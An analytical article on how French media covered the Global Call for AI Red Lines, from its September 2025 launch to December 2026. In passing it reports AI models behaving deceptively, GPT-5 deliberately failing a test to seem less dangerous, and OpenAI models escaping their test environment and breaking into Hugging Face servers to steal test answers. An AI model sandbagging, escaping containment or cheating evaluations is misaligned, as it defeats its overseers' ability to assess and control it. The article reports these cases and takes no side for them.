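# French press coverage of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025

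## The appeal and what journalists were given

The Global Call for AI Red Lines (in French, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*) is an open appeal that more than 200 public figures published on 22 September 2025, as heads of state and government were arriving in New York for the UN General Assembly's annual debate. They asked governments to agree, by the end of 2026, on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that an international agreement would ban under all circumstances. Ten Nobel laureates signed, as did several employees of the largest AI companies. Three organisations ran the campaign: the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit working on major AI risks; The Future Society, a non-profit founded in 2014 that advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley.

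CeSIA started the appeal. Its executive director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, trained as an engineer at the École nationale des ponts et chaussées and teaches a course on AI safety at the École normale supérieure. Segerie (2026) describes himself in *CV Segerie 2026* as the appeal's initiator and co-lead, heading a team of seven. The French group EffiSciences set up CeSIA in May 2024, according to CeSIA's page on Manifund, a site where projects look for donors. *Announcing CeSIA* describes its brief as French and European, mostly education and information about AI risks. The team had co-organised a symposium around the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Some members thought they could finish the appeal within ten days of the summit, but it took about seven months. CeSIA's role gave French newsrooms a domestic angle on a UN story and someone to interview in Paris.

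### The text in two languages

The appeal runs to four short paragraphs. The signatories begin by acknowledging that AI has immense potential, then warn that it could soon far surpass human abilities and worsen six risks: engineered pandemics, widespread disinformation, the manipulation of people (including children), threats to national and international security, mass unemployment and systematic violations of human rights. They do not rank these risks or explain how AI would cause any of them.

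The second paragraph contains the appeal's only claim about existing systems. The signatories write that some advanced AI systems have behaved in deceptive and harmful ways, yet people are giving these systems more autonomy. They then raise loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, but they put it more mildly, saying that many experts warn "meaningful human control" will become harder to exert in the coming years. They give no example of the deception, though the organisers' FAQ on the campaign's site cites a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues as evidence of models resisting control. The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had reservations about this part of the appeal. On the day of the launch, he wrote in *AI red lines* that he had signed although he could not fully endorse the word "soon" and took a different view of what current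 models are doing.

The appeal then calls on governments to act before it is too late and agree on "clear and verifiable" red lines that build on existing international frameworks and AI companies' voluntary commitments. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the companies had promised to set out thresholds for intolerable risk but were free to choose their own. The appeal ends by setting a deadline of the end of 2026 and asking that the red lines be operational and robustly enforced.

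The French text follows the English paragraph by paragraph, with some shifts:

| English | French | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| engineered pandemics | pandémies artificielles | literally "artificial pandemics" |
| disinformation, then manipulation | manipulation, then disinformation | "large-scale" goes with manipulation in English, with disinformation in French |
| security concerns | menaces pour la sécurité | "threats" instead of "concerns" |
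| experts at the forefront of development | experts à la pointe du domaine | leaders of the field, not necessarily builders of AI |
| enforce existing global frameworks | cadres juridiques mondiaux, "tout en les renforçant" | "strengthen" instead of "enforce"; the frameworks become legal ones |
| shared thresholds | règles communes | "common rules" |
| international agreement | accord politique international | the French has the extra word "political" |

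Most of these changes are normal in translation, but *pandémies artificielles* is unusual. The English phrase means an outbreak of a pathogen that somebody has designed or modified. The French adjective is the same one used in *intelligence artificielle*, and a reader could reasonably wonder whether the pandemic is man-made, fake, or something that affects computers.

The phrase *accord politique* matters more. Diplomats generally use it for a commitment between governments that lacks the legal force of a treaty, whereas the organisers' press release warned of what would happen without "binding international rules". The plan in their FAQ includes both. By the end of 2026, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would launch talks on a binding treaty through a joint ministerial statement. The deadline therefore applied to a political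 commitment, with the treaty to come later, so the French wording is more exact on this point. The adjective was not a translator's addition, since it also appears in English in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer that Segerie published on the OECD's AI policy site with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded CHAI.

### Uses and behaviours

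The appeal calls for red lines but does not specify any. Journalists had to open the FAQ for examples, which the organisers divide into uses and behaviours.

A red line on a use of AI restricts people. The FAQ's examples include bans on delegating the authority to launch nuclear weapons to an AI system and on using AI for mass surveillance. The surveillance ban bars a government or company from using a system this way, even if the system is capable of it.

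A red line on behaviour restricts the system itself, and therefore its developer. The organisers suggest prohibiting systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing meaningful control of them. In their explainer, Segerie and Russell add that a behavioural line has to hold even when a user tells the system to cross it, and that developers should have to show in advance that it will hold, much as the operator of a nuclear plant must show that the plant is safe before switching it on. Impersonation can be banned as a use or as a behaviour. Banning the use would stop a fraudster from having a model imitate somebody's voice, while banning the behaviour would require the developer to build a model that never claims to be human, whoever asks it to.

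*Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) mentioned two such examples, nuclear launch and mass surveillance, the day after the appeal came out. But the organisers warn that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific red line, and that the definitions will have to come from "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". They also note that the FAQ may not reflect the views of every signatory. A reporter could therefore write that the signatories want governments to agree on red lines and that the organisers have suggested some. A headline saying that ten Nobel laureates called for a ban on autonomous weapons, another of the FAQ's examples, would go beyond what they jointly signed.

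### The release, the announcement and the briefing

Journalists could also work from the campaign's English-language press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), which lists slightly different dangers from the appeal. It leaves out mass unemployment and manipulation and adds loss of human control, which the appeal mentions separately in a cautious sentence about expert opinion. The organisers also cited recent cases of delusion and suicide linked to AI, which the appeal does not mention, and presented them as early signs of far greater dangers. They offered the international accords on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents for an agreement.

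The release gives the launch figures as more than 200 prominent individuals, 70 organisations, 10 Nobel laureates and 9 former heads of state or ministers. Those named include former Irish president Mary Robinson, economist Joseph Stiglitz and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The "industry leaders and executives" listed include OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. These three signed as individuals, and none of their employers is among the signatory organisations on the campaign's site, though a hurried reader could take the listing for corporate support.

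The organisers also gave reporters six quotations, from Ressa, Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the former General Assembly president Csaba Kőrösi and Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). None came from Segerie or from anyone at a French institution, so a French reporter who wanted a local quotation had to ask for one. The release identifies Russell only as a Berkeley professor. It names CHAI as a co-organiser but does not mention his connection to it, so a reporter who did not know he had founded CHAI might have taken his words for an outside endorsement.

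Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, announced the appeal at the UN that morning and urged governments to define what AI should never be allowed to do. She was speaking at a ceremony for the organisation's 80th birthday, which the UN's *UN marks 80th anniversary of its founding* (2025) describes as one of "music, memories and messages of peace". China Daily reported that she was one of three eminent speakers, alongside the former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and the former Norwegian prime minister Gro Harlem Brundtland. Although the announcement took place at the UN, the campaign did not gain UN backing from it, because Ressa was a guest speaker and the General Assembly took no decision on the appeal.

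Segerie briefed reporters the same day. Hayden Field's *A 'global call for AI red lines' sounds the alarm* (2025), in The Verge, reports him as saying that the aim was to prevent large and possibly irreversible harms rather than react "after a major incident occurs". He also argued that countries that cannot yet agree on what they want to do with AI can at least agree on limits. This is probably the clearest short argument for the appeal in the launch material, but it is missing from the release. AFP sent out *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) from New York by the end of the day.

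### Who had signed, and when

The totals on the campaign's site have since grown, so they no longer match those in old articles. By mid-2026 the organisers counted more than 300 prominent figures, more than 90 organisations, 11 former heads of state and ministers, and 15 "Nobel Prize and Turing Award recipients". Because the last figure includes winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, it cannot be compared with the 10 Nobel laureates counted at the launch. The early counts also differ, with more than 50 organisations in Segerie and Russell's explainer and 70 in the release.

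In 2026, the signatories on the site included four people likely to be familiar to French journalists: the climate scientist Jean Jouzel, the former environment minister Brice Lalonde, the Sorbonne AI professor Laurence Devillers, and Thibaut Bruttin, the director general of Reporters Without Borders. It is unclear whether any of them had signed by 22 September 2025, because the release doesn't mention them and the site doesn't give dates. They are not in the initial signatories section of a separate page, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*, but this is weak evidence that they signed later, since Hinton and Bengio, who had certainly signed by then, are not in it either.

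The site lists twelve people with some claim to a Nobel prize. Nine won one themselves, and Üzümcü received the 2013 Peace Prize on behalf of the OPCW. The other two, Jouzel and the Italian scientist Riccardo Valentini, are listed as sharing the prize awarded to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a body. Without them the total is ten, the figure given at launch. Jouzel may have signed later, or the organisers may not have counted him at first. In either case, a launch-week article that includes him among the ten laureates would need another source.

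The French people the site lists as initial signatories are less well known. They include the philosopher Anne Alombert of Université Paris 8; Thibaut Giraud, who runs the YouTube philosophy channel "Monsieur Phi"; and Olivier Grisel, a core developer of the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Two French members of the European Parliament, the Green David Cormand and the conservative Christophe Gomart, appear only in the general list.

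### Two objections

Critics complained that the signatories wanted red lines without saying where to draw them. The American site Gizmodo mocked the appeal in a headline as an urgent call for governments to "think about maybe doing something". Other readers found even the FAQ's examples too loose. One pointed out that a ban on self-replication might cover evolutionary algorithms, a long-established technique in which programs copy and vary candidate solutions.

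The organisers replied partly that scientists and diplomats should draw the lines. In their explainer, Segerie and Russell also describe how this could work. Policymakers, regulators and experts would first set one boundary within which a behaviour is clearly acceptable and another beyond which it clearly is not. They would then work through cases in the grey area until little ambiguity remains, after which the developer would have to prove that its system stays on the acceptable side. Segerie and Russell think self-replication should be fairly easy to define because it consists of identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is harder, since a system might gather extra computing power for a harmless task set by its user. They suggest defining it roughly as an action that leaves the system substantially more able to achieve goals in future.

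This method is reasonable but slow, and the appeal gave governments fifteen months. Segerie and Russell also concede that even with a perfect definition, the developers of many current language models probably could not prove that their systems comply.

The other complaint came from people who already feared an AI catastrophe and were disappointed that the appeal didn't mention human extinction. The organisers answered that they had hesitated over the word and deliberately left it out, because it would have prevented most of the former heads of state and the organisations from signing. They had settled on the loss of meaningful human control instead. They regard this as the step before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction, and early signatories and advisers had told them it was more concrete for policymakers. One reader asked whether "prevented" meant anything more specific than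 that the word was off-putting. Another asked why the examples left out superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The organisers replied that the proposed red line on self-improvement would cover the precursors of such a system. The reader responded that AI companies already use AI in their own research, so somebody would have to decide how much of that counts as a system improving itself.

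The claim about who would have refused to sign is plausible, but it rests on the organisers' word. The material reporters had also raised the idea of extinction. Segerie and Russell use the word in their explainer, and Russell implies it in the release when he says that advanced AI could be the most significant event in human history and that world powers must "ensure it is not the last".

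## How French news organisations reported the launch

Agence France-Presse (AFP), the Paris-based news agency, provides the best evidence of how a French news organisation handled the launch. Its choices matter more than a single newspaper's because subscribing outlets may print its reports whole, shorten them or rewrite them. The evidence on Le Monde is much weaker. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the appeal's initiator, lists it among the outlets that mentioned the appeal, but gives no headline or date.

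AFP's English report of 22 September is about 250 words long, in ten short paragraphs. French newsrooms may have received a different version, because AFP also writes in French and a French desk can choose another opening, add a quotation or phone someone in Paris. The English report still shows what an AFP journalist used from the organisers' material and what they left out.

### AFP and the press release

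| | Global Call for AI Red Lines, press release | AFP, English report |
|---|---|---|
| Who is calling, in the headline | former heads of state, Nobel laureates, thought leaders | scientists |
| Deadline of end-2026 | first sentence | eighth paragraph of ten |
| First specific dangers | engineered pandemics, disinformation | AI in command of nuclear arsenals, autonomous weapons |
| Signatories named | Mary Robinson, Joseph Stiglitz, Geoffrey Hinton and others | none |
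| People quoted | six | none (all quotations come from the appeal) |
| Precedents | accords on biological weapons and human cloning | none |
| Organisers | named | "creators of the letter" |

The organisers wanted coverage to focus on the range of signatories. In the second paragraph of their release, they called that range unprecedented and said that concern had spread "beyond the AI scientific community" to economics, human rights and diplomacy. AFP's headline attributed the call to scientists. The article's first sentence was fairer, citing "technology veterans, politicians and Nobel Prize winners", but anyone who saw only the headline would have taken the call for another warning from researchers.

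AFP also narrowed the definition, describing red lines as internationally agreed bans on *uses* of AI, whereas the organisers' definition covers both uses and behaviours. AFP's examples were command of nuclear arsenals, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, social scoring, cyberattacks and impersonation. All of these, as AFP describes them, involve people misusing a system or giving it too much power. The organisers list cyberattacks under behaviours, as the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can attack infrastructure, but AFP wrote of "allowing AI to be used" for them. AFP left out systems that copy themselves without authorisation and systems that people cannot shut down, the two examples that deal most directly with loss of control. Both seem to have been among the organisers' examples from the start, because readers argue about them in the comments under *Global call for AI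 red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, the organisers' post on the discussion forum LessWrong.

AFP's last paragraph does mention loss of control, in the appeal's sentence about experts who warn that human control will become harder to exert. But AFP cut the appeal's preceding sentence, about systems that have already behaved deceptively and are nevertheless getting more autonomy. The words "Left unchecked" refer to those systems in the appeal, but in AFP's report they follow a list that runs from pandemics to unemployment, so the reader has to guess what they refer to. The cut also removed the appeal's only claim about what AI does today.

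Editors often shorten agency copy by cutting from the bottom. AFP put the organisers' examples in the sixth and seventh paragraphs and the appeal's own list of risks in the ninth. An editor who kept only the first seven paragraphs would print examples that the signatories had not jointly endorsed, and omit the deadline and all the specific risks listed in the appeal they had signed.

AFP was careful about attribution. It credited the examples to the people behind the campaign, said that these "could be" red lines, and wrote that scientists working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed, without implying that the companies had. "Scientists" is a little imprecise, since the Anthropic signatory in the release is the company's head of information security. AFP was roughly right that the signatories wanted red lines "in place" by the end of the following year, though any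 treaty was to come later.

AFP's report did not mention CeSIA or the other two organisers. It named four companies but no people, and it called the appeal "a letter" without giving its name. It also left out Maria Ressa's announcement at the UN and quoted no critic, independent expert, government or company.

### What subscribers did with AFP's text

SpaceDaily, a space-news site, ran AFP's full report under the agency's own headline. Several Asian outlets made more changes. Their versions show how much a subscriber can alter a story while barely changing AFP's sentences, but they are not evidence of what French editors did.

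The biggest change from AFP's report is in the headline of Malay Mail's *Scientists, Nobel laureates say AI must not cross red lines* (2025), which also lists red lines "on weapons, surveillance and manipulation". In AFP's report, weapons and surveillance are among the organisers' examples of possible bans, while manipulation comes from the appeal's list of risks that AI could make worse. The Malaysian editors merged the two lists and attributed the result to Nobel laureates, a mistake AFP had avoided.

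Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, published AFP's English report as *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' in open letter* (2025) at 6.47 a.m. on 23 September. This was 12.47 a.m. in Paris, so the report was available to any newsroom preparing Tuesday morning's news. RTHK's editors took the UN out of the headline and reused AFP's definition of a red line as the picture caption. This gave prominence to the narrower definition, which covers uses but not behaviours.

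The Jakarta Post moved AFP's second paragraph up as a summary under the headline of *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines'* (2025). Its readers therefore saw the 200 signatories, the ten laureates and the four companies mentioned before any explanation of what a red line might be. The paper also gave the story a Washington dateline, while other outlets used New York.

CGTN, China's state-run international broadcaster, put its own name in the byline and lightly edited AFP's wording, mostly by moving the word "Monday". *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines'* (2025), published in Bangladesh by The Financial Express on 24 September, appears to stop after AFP's third paragraph. If so, it reported that famous people wanted red lines but did not explain what a red line was, what it might forbid or when the signatories wanted an agreement.

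### Three hundred mentions

Segerie reports the organisers' own count of more than 300 media mentions of the appeal worldwide. He does not give the French share or explain what counts as a mention. If every site that carries an agency report counts separately, the same 250-word text would produce six mentions across SpaceDaily and the five Asian outlets.

He picks out The New York Times, the BBC, Le Monde, Time, NBC and the agencies AP and AFP. Le Monde is the only French newspaper among them. It may have mentioned the appeal in a reporter's own article, a rewritten agency report or a line in a longer piece about something else, so the quality of its coverage is unclear. It is also unclear whether Le Monde's readers learned that the appeal had started in Paris.

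Elsewhere in his CV, Segerie writes that Le Monde and the business daily Les Échos have featured or cited CeSIA, and that he has appeared on the television channel TF1 and the public radio station France Inter. He does not date any of this or connect it with the appeal, and he links the TF1 appearance to an event called Innovation Days. These entries show that CeSIA had some access to the national media, but they are not evidence of launch coverage. He does not mention the public news broadcaster France Info, but the omission means little because people choose the outlets on a CV to impress and don't try to list them all.

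The appeal also coincided with a much larger French story. On 22 September, also at the UN in New York, President Emmanuel Macron announced that France recognised the State of Palestine, just after Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and Portugal had done the same. Showing that this kept the appeal off French front pages would require evidence from the newsrooms or at least a comparison of their pages. Macron's speech could also have increased coverage of the appeal, since it gave French journalists a reason to be at the UN.

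### One sentence on LinuxFr

One French-language account of the launch came from outside the professional press. On 6 October, *Nouvelles sur l’IA de septembre 2025* (Moonz, 2025) gave the appeal a single sentence on LinuxFr.org, a community site about Linux and free software. The sentence appears in a list of short items, below a long piece on Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Moonz, a pseudonymous contributor, says the monthly review involves almost no original research and mainly selects and summarises material from the weekly newsletter of the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz. The appeal, started by the Paris organisation CeSIA, thus reached these French readers through an American newsletter, and the item does not name CeSIA.

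In a sentence of about 35 words, Moonz writes that a group of experts, politicians and other public figures wants red lines on the development of AI, with real regulatory mechanisms to impose them. It doesn't mention Nobel prizes, the UN, the number of signatories or the deadline, and it gives no example of a red line. The appeal asks for verifiable red lines and robust enforcement. AFP mentions neither, but Moonz includes enforcement. Moonz also refers to the development of AI instead of its use, which is closer to the idea that some of the limits would apply to the companies that build AI systems.

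The next item on Moonz's page announces *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligent AI under present conditions would almost certainly cause human extinction. The organisers had deliberately kept extinction out of their appeal, but here it appears one line later. Moonz then describes research by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research in which GPT-5 could show unwanted behaviours, such as deliberately failing a test to avoid seeming too dangerous. This is the kind of deceptive behaviour that the appeal mentions and AFP cut, though Moonz does not make the connection.

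Moonz's review ends with about thirty links that had appeared on LinuxFr, nearly all of them about AI. Judging by their titles, none concerns the appeal. Several are about harms people could already observe: the environmental damage caused by AI, the dismissal of 200 workers by Google's subcontractors, chatbots that repeat false information, and LinkedIn's use of personal data to train its models. LinuxFr's readers were very interested in AI and had many worries about it, but they paid little attention to the appeal. However, a few dozen links from a site for programmers cannot represent the French press as a whole.

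### The objections that readers missed

Neither AFP nor Moonz reported any objection to the appeal, including the obvious one that the signatories had not said where the red lines should be. Two other objections, both from the comments on *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, are directly relevant to what AFP chose to print.

One commenter wrote that winning a Nobel prize or leading a country does not mean that somebody understands the subject. AFP mentioned the laureates in its first two paragraphs but named none of them, so its readers could not judge their expertise. The list on the campaign's site partly supports the objection. Of the nine people there who won a Nobel prize themselves, only Hinton and John Hopfield won it for work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Three are economists, two won the Peace Prize, one is a chemist and one is a physicist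 in another field. Expertise in AI matters more for judging how soon AI will surpass human abilities than for deciding whether governments should negotiate at all, a question on which a former president or an economist may have something useful to add.

The other objection concerned verification. The organisers had used the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, and a commenter pointed out that the treaty had no verification measures and that the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret weapons programme immediately after signing it. The organisers replied that they had mentioned enforcement and verification in the appeal because of this history. They suggested an inspectorate for AI companies, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and said they would see whether they could add a caveat to their FAQ.

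By mid-2026, the Global Call for AI Red Lines had added the Chemical Weapons Convention to its FAQ, explaining that it "went further" by creating a body to verify compliance, which has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles. The organisers still cite the biological weapons treaty as proof that rivals can cooperate, and do not mention the Soviet programme.

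## What French media reported as the deadline approached

French news organisations often covered proposed limits on AI in the second half of 2026, but there is little sign that they linked these to the appeal. Twelve French reports from July to December concern UN warnings about AI, French diplomacy or one of the appeal's signatories. None mentions the appeal or CeSIA in its headline or summary. By 5 December, governments had not reached the agreement that the signatories wanted.

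### The UN debates of September 2025

The UN Security Council debated AI on 24 September 2025, two days after the appeal's launch, which gave journalists a reason to return to it. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". According to the United Nations record, he called for a legally binding instrument by 2026 to ban weapons that kill without human control. He also wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both demands resemble the organisers' examples, and the first had the same deadline year as the appeal, but Guterres had already made that request before the appeal.

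Yoshua Bengio, one of the signatories, briefed the Council that day. Klare (2025) reports in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* that South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, and Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, were among those who called for formal measures on military AI. The United States was the clear opponent. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, said his government totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Klare names no other government that took this position.

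The General Assembly debated the social and economic effects of AI the next day, not its military uses. Members agreed to hold further sessions of a "global dialogue" in 2026 and 2027, and Guterres announced a 40-member scientific panel. The sessions and panel gave governments somewhere to discuss red lines but did not commit them to any.

### Can rivals agree on a ban?

The organisers rely mostly on history to argue that rivals can agree on bans. On the campaign's site, Global Call for AI Red Lines, they cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which states negotiated at the height of the Cold War. But Kratsios had objected to international bodies having authority over AI, and had not denied that rivals can agree on bans. The superpowers also had a strong interest in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because other countries gave up the right to nuclear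 weapons while the five that already had them kept theirs. Red lines on AI, by contrast, would mainly restrict the countries that are ahead.

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons give the organisers a second set of precedents. Middle powers and campaign groups secured both treaties although the largest military powers refused to join. In its February 2026 newsletter, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, CeSIA similarly argues that American opposition does not stop other countries from moving forward.

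A coalition without the United States or China could set conditions for companies that sell AI on its territory, as the European Union already does. It would have less control over what those companies do in their laboratories. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from their test environment during internal evaluations. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* reports that the models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to their test. A rule that applied only when a model went on sale would have taken effect too late to prevent this.

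Talks between Washington and Beijing may be more promising. The two governments agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the "AI superpowers" would start talking. According to CeSIA's *Téléphone rouge*, both countries were willing to discuss how to keep the most powerful models out of the wrong hands. The American government therefore seems more open to limits negotiated with its main rival than to limits set through the UN. CeSIA compares these talks to the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, but sees a serious difficulty because diplomats are used to nuclear arsenals, which take about a decade to develop, while AI advances within months.

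Some company leaders have supported international rules. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a global treaty with verification, signed by China, was possible. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In its newsletter, CeSIA treats these remarks as evidence that industry and scientists agree, but it also reports that pressure from competitors led Anthropic to abandon a promise never to train or deploy a new model without sufficient safety measures. The remarks therefore do not reliably show what the companies would accept in a treaty.

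### From the launch to December 2026

The organisers held six workshops in five countries in the first six months, starting in New York in October 2025. Two were in Paris. They say that the same six dangers came up independently each time: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. But the same organisers convened all the workshops, so the results were not fully independent. The list leaves out mass unemployment, one of the risks in the appeal, and mass surveillance, which AFP had given as an example of a possible red line.

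The organisers had hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries sent delegations, but the final declaration set out seven voluntary principles, called "chakras". CeSIA counted 15 uses of the word "voluntary" in the declaration. Kratsios repeated the American rejection of global governance. CeSIA helped run a workshop on unacceptable risks alongside the summit.

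France held the G7 presidency until 31 December, the appeal's deadline, and had announced that it would work towards a global consensus on AI safety. In March, CeSIA co-organised a round table at Sciences Po in Paris as part of the G7 preparations. Bengio took part along with French, British, Indian and Swiss diplomats and experts, according to CeSIA's *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions* (2026). At their summit in June, the G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of several AI companies. According to CeSIA's *La dernière invention ?*, President Macron said he was working on a platform for "a few democracies" to cooperate on the risks. This was a much smaller project than a global agreement and would leave out China.

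The UN dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The organisers had wanted it to produce a document defining clear and verifiable red lines. Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'* mentions no such document. Guterres asked for common ways of testing systems, human decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, and a pledge on child safety. One part of the pledge is close to a red line because it would bar companies from letting their AI generate sexual images of children. The organisers' FAQ contains a similar ban. The next session is in New York in May 2027, well after the appeal's deadline.

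CeSIA found more encouragement in the 1,534 submissions that governments, companies, universities and campaign groups had sent to the dialogue. By its count, 73% mentioned safety, and binding measures were more popular than voluntary ones, even among companies. The figures cover only those who chose to write to the UN, and CeSIA has an interest in the result, though it has published the submissions so that others can check. CeSIA also helped to draft the red lines in a model treaty that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published that month. They include bans on autonomous cyberweapons and on circumventing human control. The model treaty was much closer to a legal text than the campaign's original four paragraphs, but specialists, not governments, had written it.

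France, which was presiding over the Security Council, called a meeting on AI for 23 September 2026, a year and a day after the launch. Altman attended in person and Amodei by video.

Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026) reports that Guterres asked governments on 24 November to create a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. He probably would not have asked if governments had already agreed on one, and his deadline falls almost a year after the appeal's. With less than four weeks left before the appeal's deadline, there was no sign of the UN resolution or the ministerial statement in the organisers' plan.

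### What French newsrooms reported

Seven of the twelve French reports come from the French edition of Euronews. This pan-European broadcaster publishes many of the same stories in other languages, so its choices are weak evidence of what editors in Paris thought important. The other five come from Journal du Geek, 24matins, Public Sénat, Le Grand Continent and Intelligence Online. It is unclear whether Le Monde or France Info returned to the appeal. Headlines and summaries are evidence only of what an outlet put first, since an article may mention a campaign further down.

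The earliest of the twelve dates from July 2026. CeSIA's newsletters provide slight evidence about the months before that. In four issues between February and July, CeSIA cites French media eight times, including Le Monde twice and Les Échos once, but never for a story about its own campaign. Although the newsletter is a digest of AI news and doesn't collect CeSIA's press cuttings, one might expect it to include a major French article on the campaign.

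On 2 July, before the Geneva dialogue, Euronews published *La marge pour réguler l'IA se réduit, l'ONU alerte sur les inégalités* (2026). The headline was about UN concerns over the shrinking room for regulation and the danger of inequality. On the dialogue's opening day, Euronews reported in *Profit avant sécurité* (2026) that a different coalition had accused AI of harming children. This coalition's complaint was narrower than the appeal's and fitted Guterres's pledge.

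In August, a Euronews headline used the phrase *ligne rouge* about a different debate, over autonomous weapons. *Robots tueurs* (2026) reports a warning from the UN and the Red Cross that humanity was about to cross a "moral red line" by letting machines kill. Anyone searching French news for *ligne rouge* and AI could easily mistake this for a follow-up to the appeal, especially as autonomous weapons are one of the organisers' examples. But the campaign against these weapons is much older than the appeal. Stuart Russell and other scientists warned against an AI arms race in 2015.

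The phrase also has a different meaning here. The UN and the Red Cross meant a moral limit that exists with or without a treaty, and they wanted regulation because the world was close to breaching it, whereas the appeal's red lines would not exist until governments agreed on them. Euronews tagged the story with weapons, drones, the UN and the Red Cross, but not with "artificial intelligence", the tag it used for its other six reports. Even CeSIA, in its May newsletter, uses *ligne rouge* to mean the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

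The reporting came closest to the appeal in September. On the 7th, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned that the most powerful AI systems could become an existential risk. 24matins' *L'ONU hausse le ton sur l'IA* (2026) says in a subheading that he wanted "common red lines", but the text below refers to common rules. Türk wanted at least the countries hosting AI and those in its supply chains to agree on these rules, and he also asked for independent verification. This is close to the appeal's demand for clear and verifiable limits, but the article does not mention the appeal or CeSIA. Euronews' *Le chef des droits humains de l'ONU alerte* (2026) summarises Türk's demand as "common limits".

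AFP's launch report had cut the appeal's sentence about deceptive systems, but these later reports covered such behaviour, probably because journalists now had actual incidents to report. A year after the launch, 24matins told its readers that some models can lie, scheme or threaten to reach a goal, and described the Hugging Face break-in. It quoted Türk as saying that an AI that escapes from its test environment is too powerful. Coirault (2026), in *« Trop puissante »* for Journal du Geek, mentioned a possible loss of human control in the headline and real incidents in the summary.

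AFP was still covering UN warnings in French. Noovo Info's *Craintes autour de l'IA* (2026), published under AFP's byline on 14 September, has a headline about the UN's call for "urgent action". Neither the headline nor the summary names the appeal, and because Noovo Info is a Quebec outlet, the article doesn't show what AFP's subscribers in France published.

The first anniversary passed in much the same way. Early on 23 September, just after midnight in New York, Euronews published *Des dirigeants réclament des garde-fous renforcés sur l'IA à l'ONU* (2026). The headline contrasted leaders who wanted stronger safeguards with Trump, who was promoting "Super Intelligence". *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), published on 30 October in Le Grand Continent, a journal of international affairs, presents French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot's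 own account of the 23 September Security Council meeting. Barrot explains that France called the meeting because of the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and describes it as the first step in a regulatory effort that will take time.

Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported on 6 November that Macron had invited researchers and industry figures to discuss AI safety at the Élysée three days later. It is unclear whether CeSIA was among the guests. On 19 November, Euronews' *Le chef des droits de l'ONU alerte* (2026) reported Türk's complaint that the world was governing AI in an almost medieval way.

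By then French editors seemed to prefer *garde-fous* (guardrails or safeguards) to *ligne rouge* (red line). *Garde-fous* appears in the headline or summary of four of the twelve reports, while *ligne rouge* appears in only one. A safeguard can be a test, a monitoring system or a voluntary promise, so a government can support safeguards without agreeing to ban anything.

On 4 December, Public Sénat, the French Senate's television channel, published an interview with Laurence Devillers, a Sorbonne professor. Its headline, *« Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs »* (Jourdin, 2026), is her warning about the lack of safeguards. The summary raises the question of whether AI could escape its creators and describes Devillers as a professor of artificial intelligence, but does not mention that she had signed the appeal, whose deadline was less than four weeks away.
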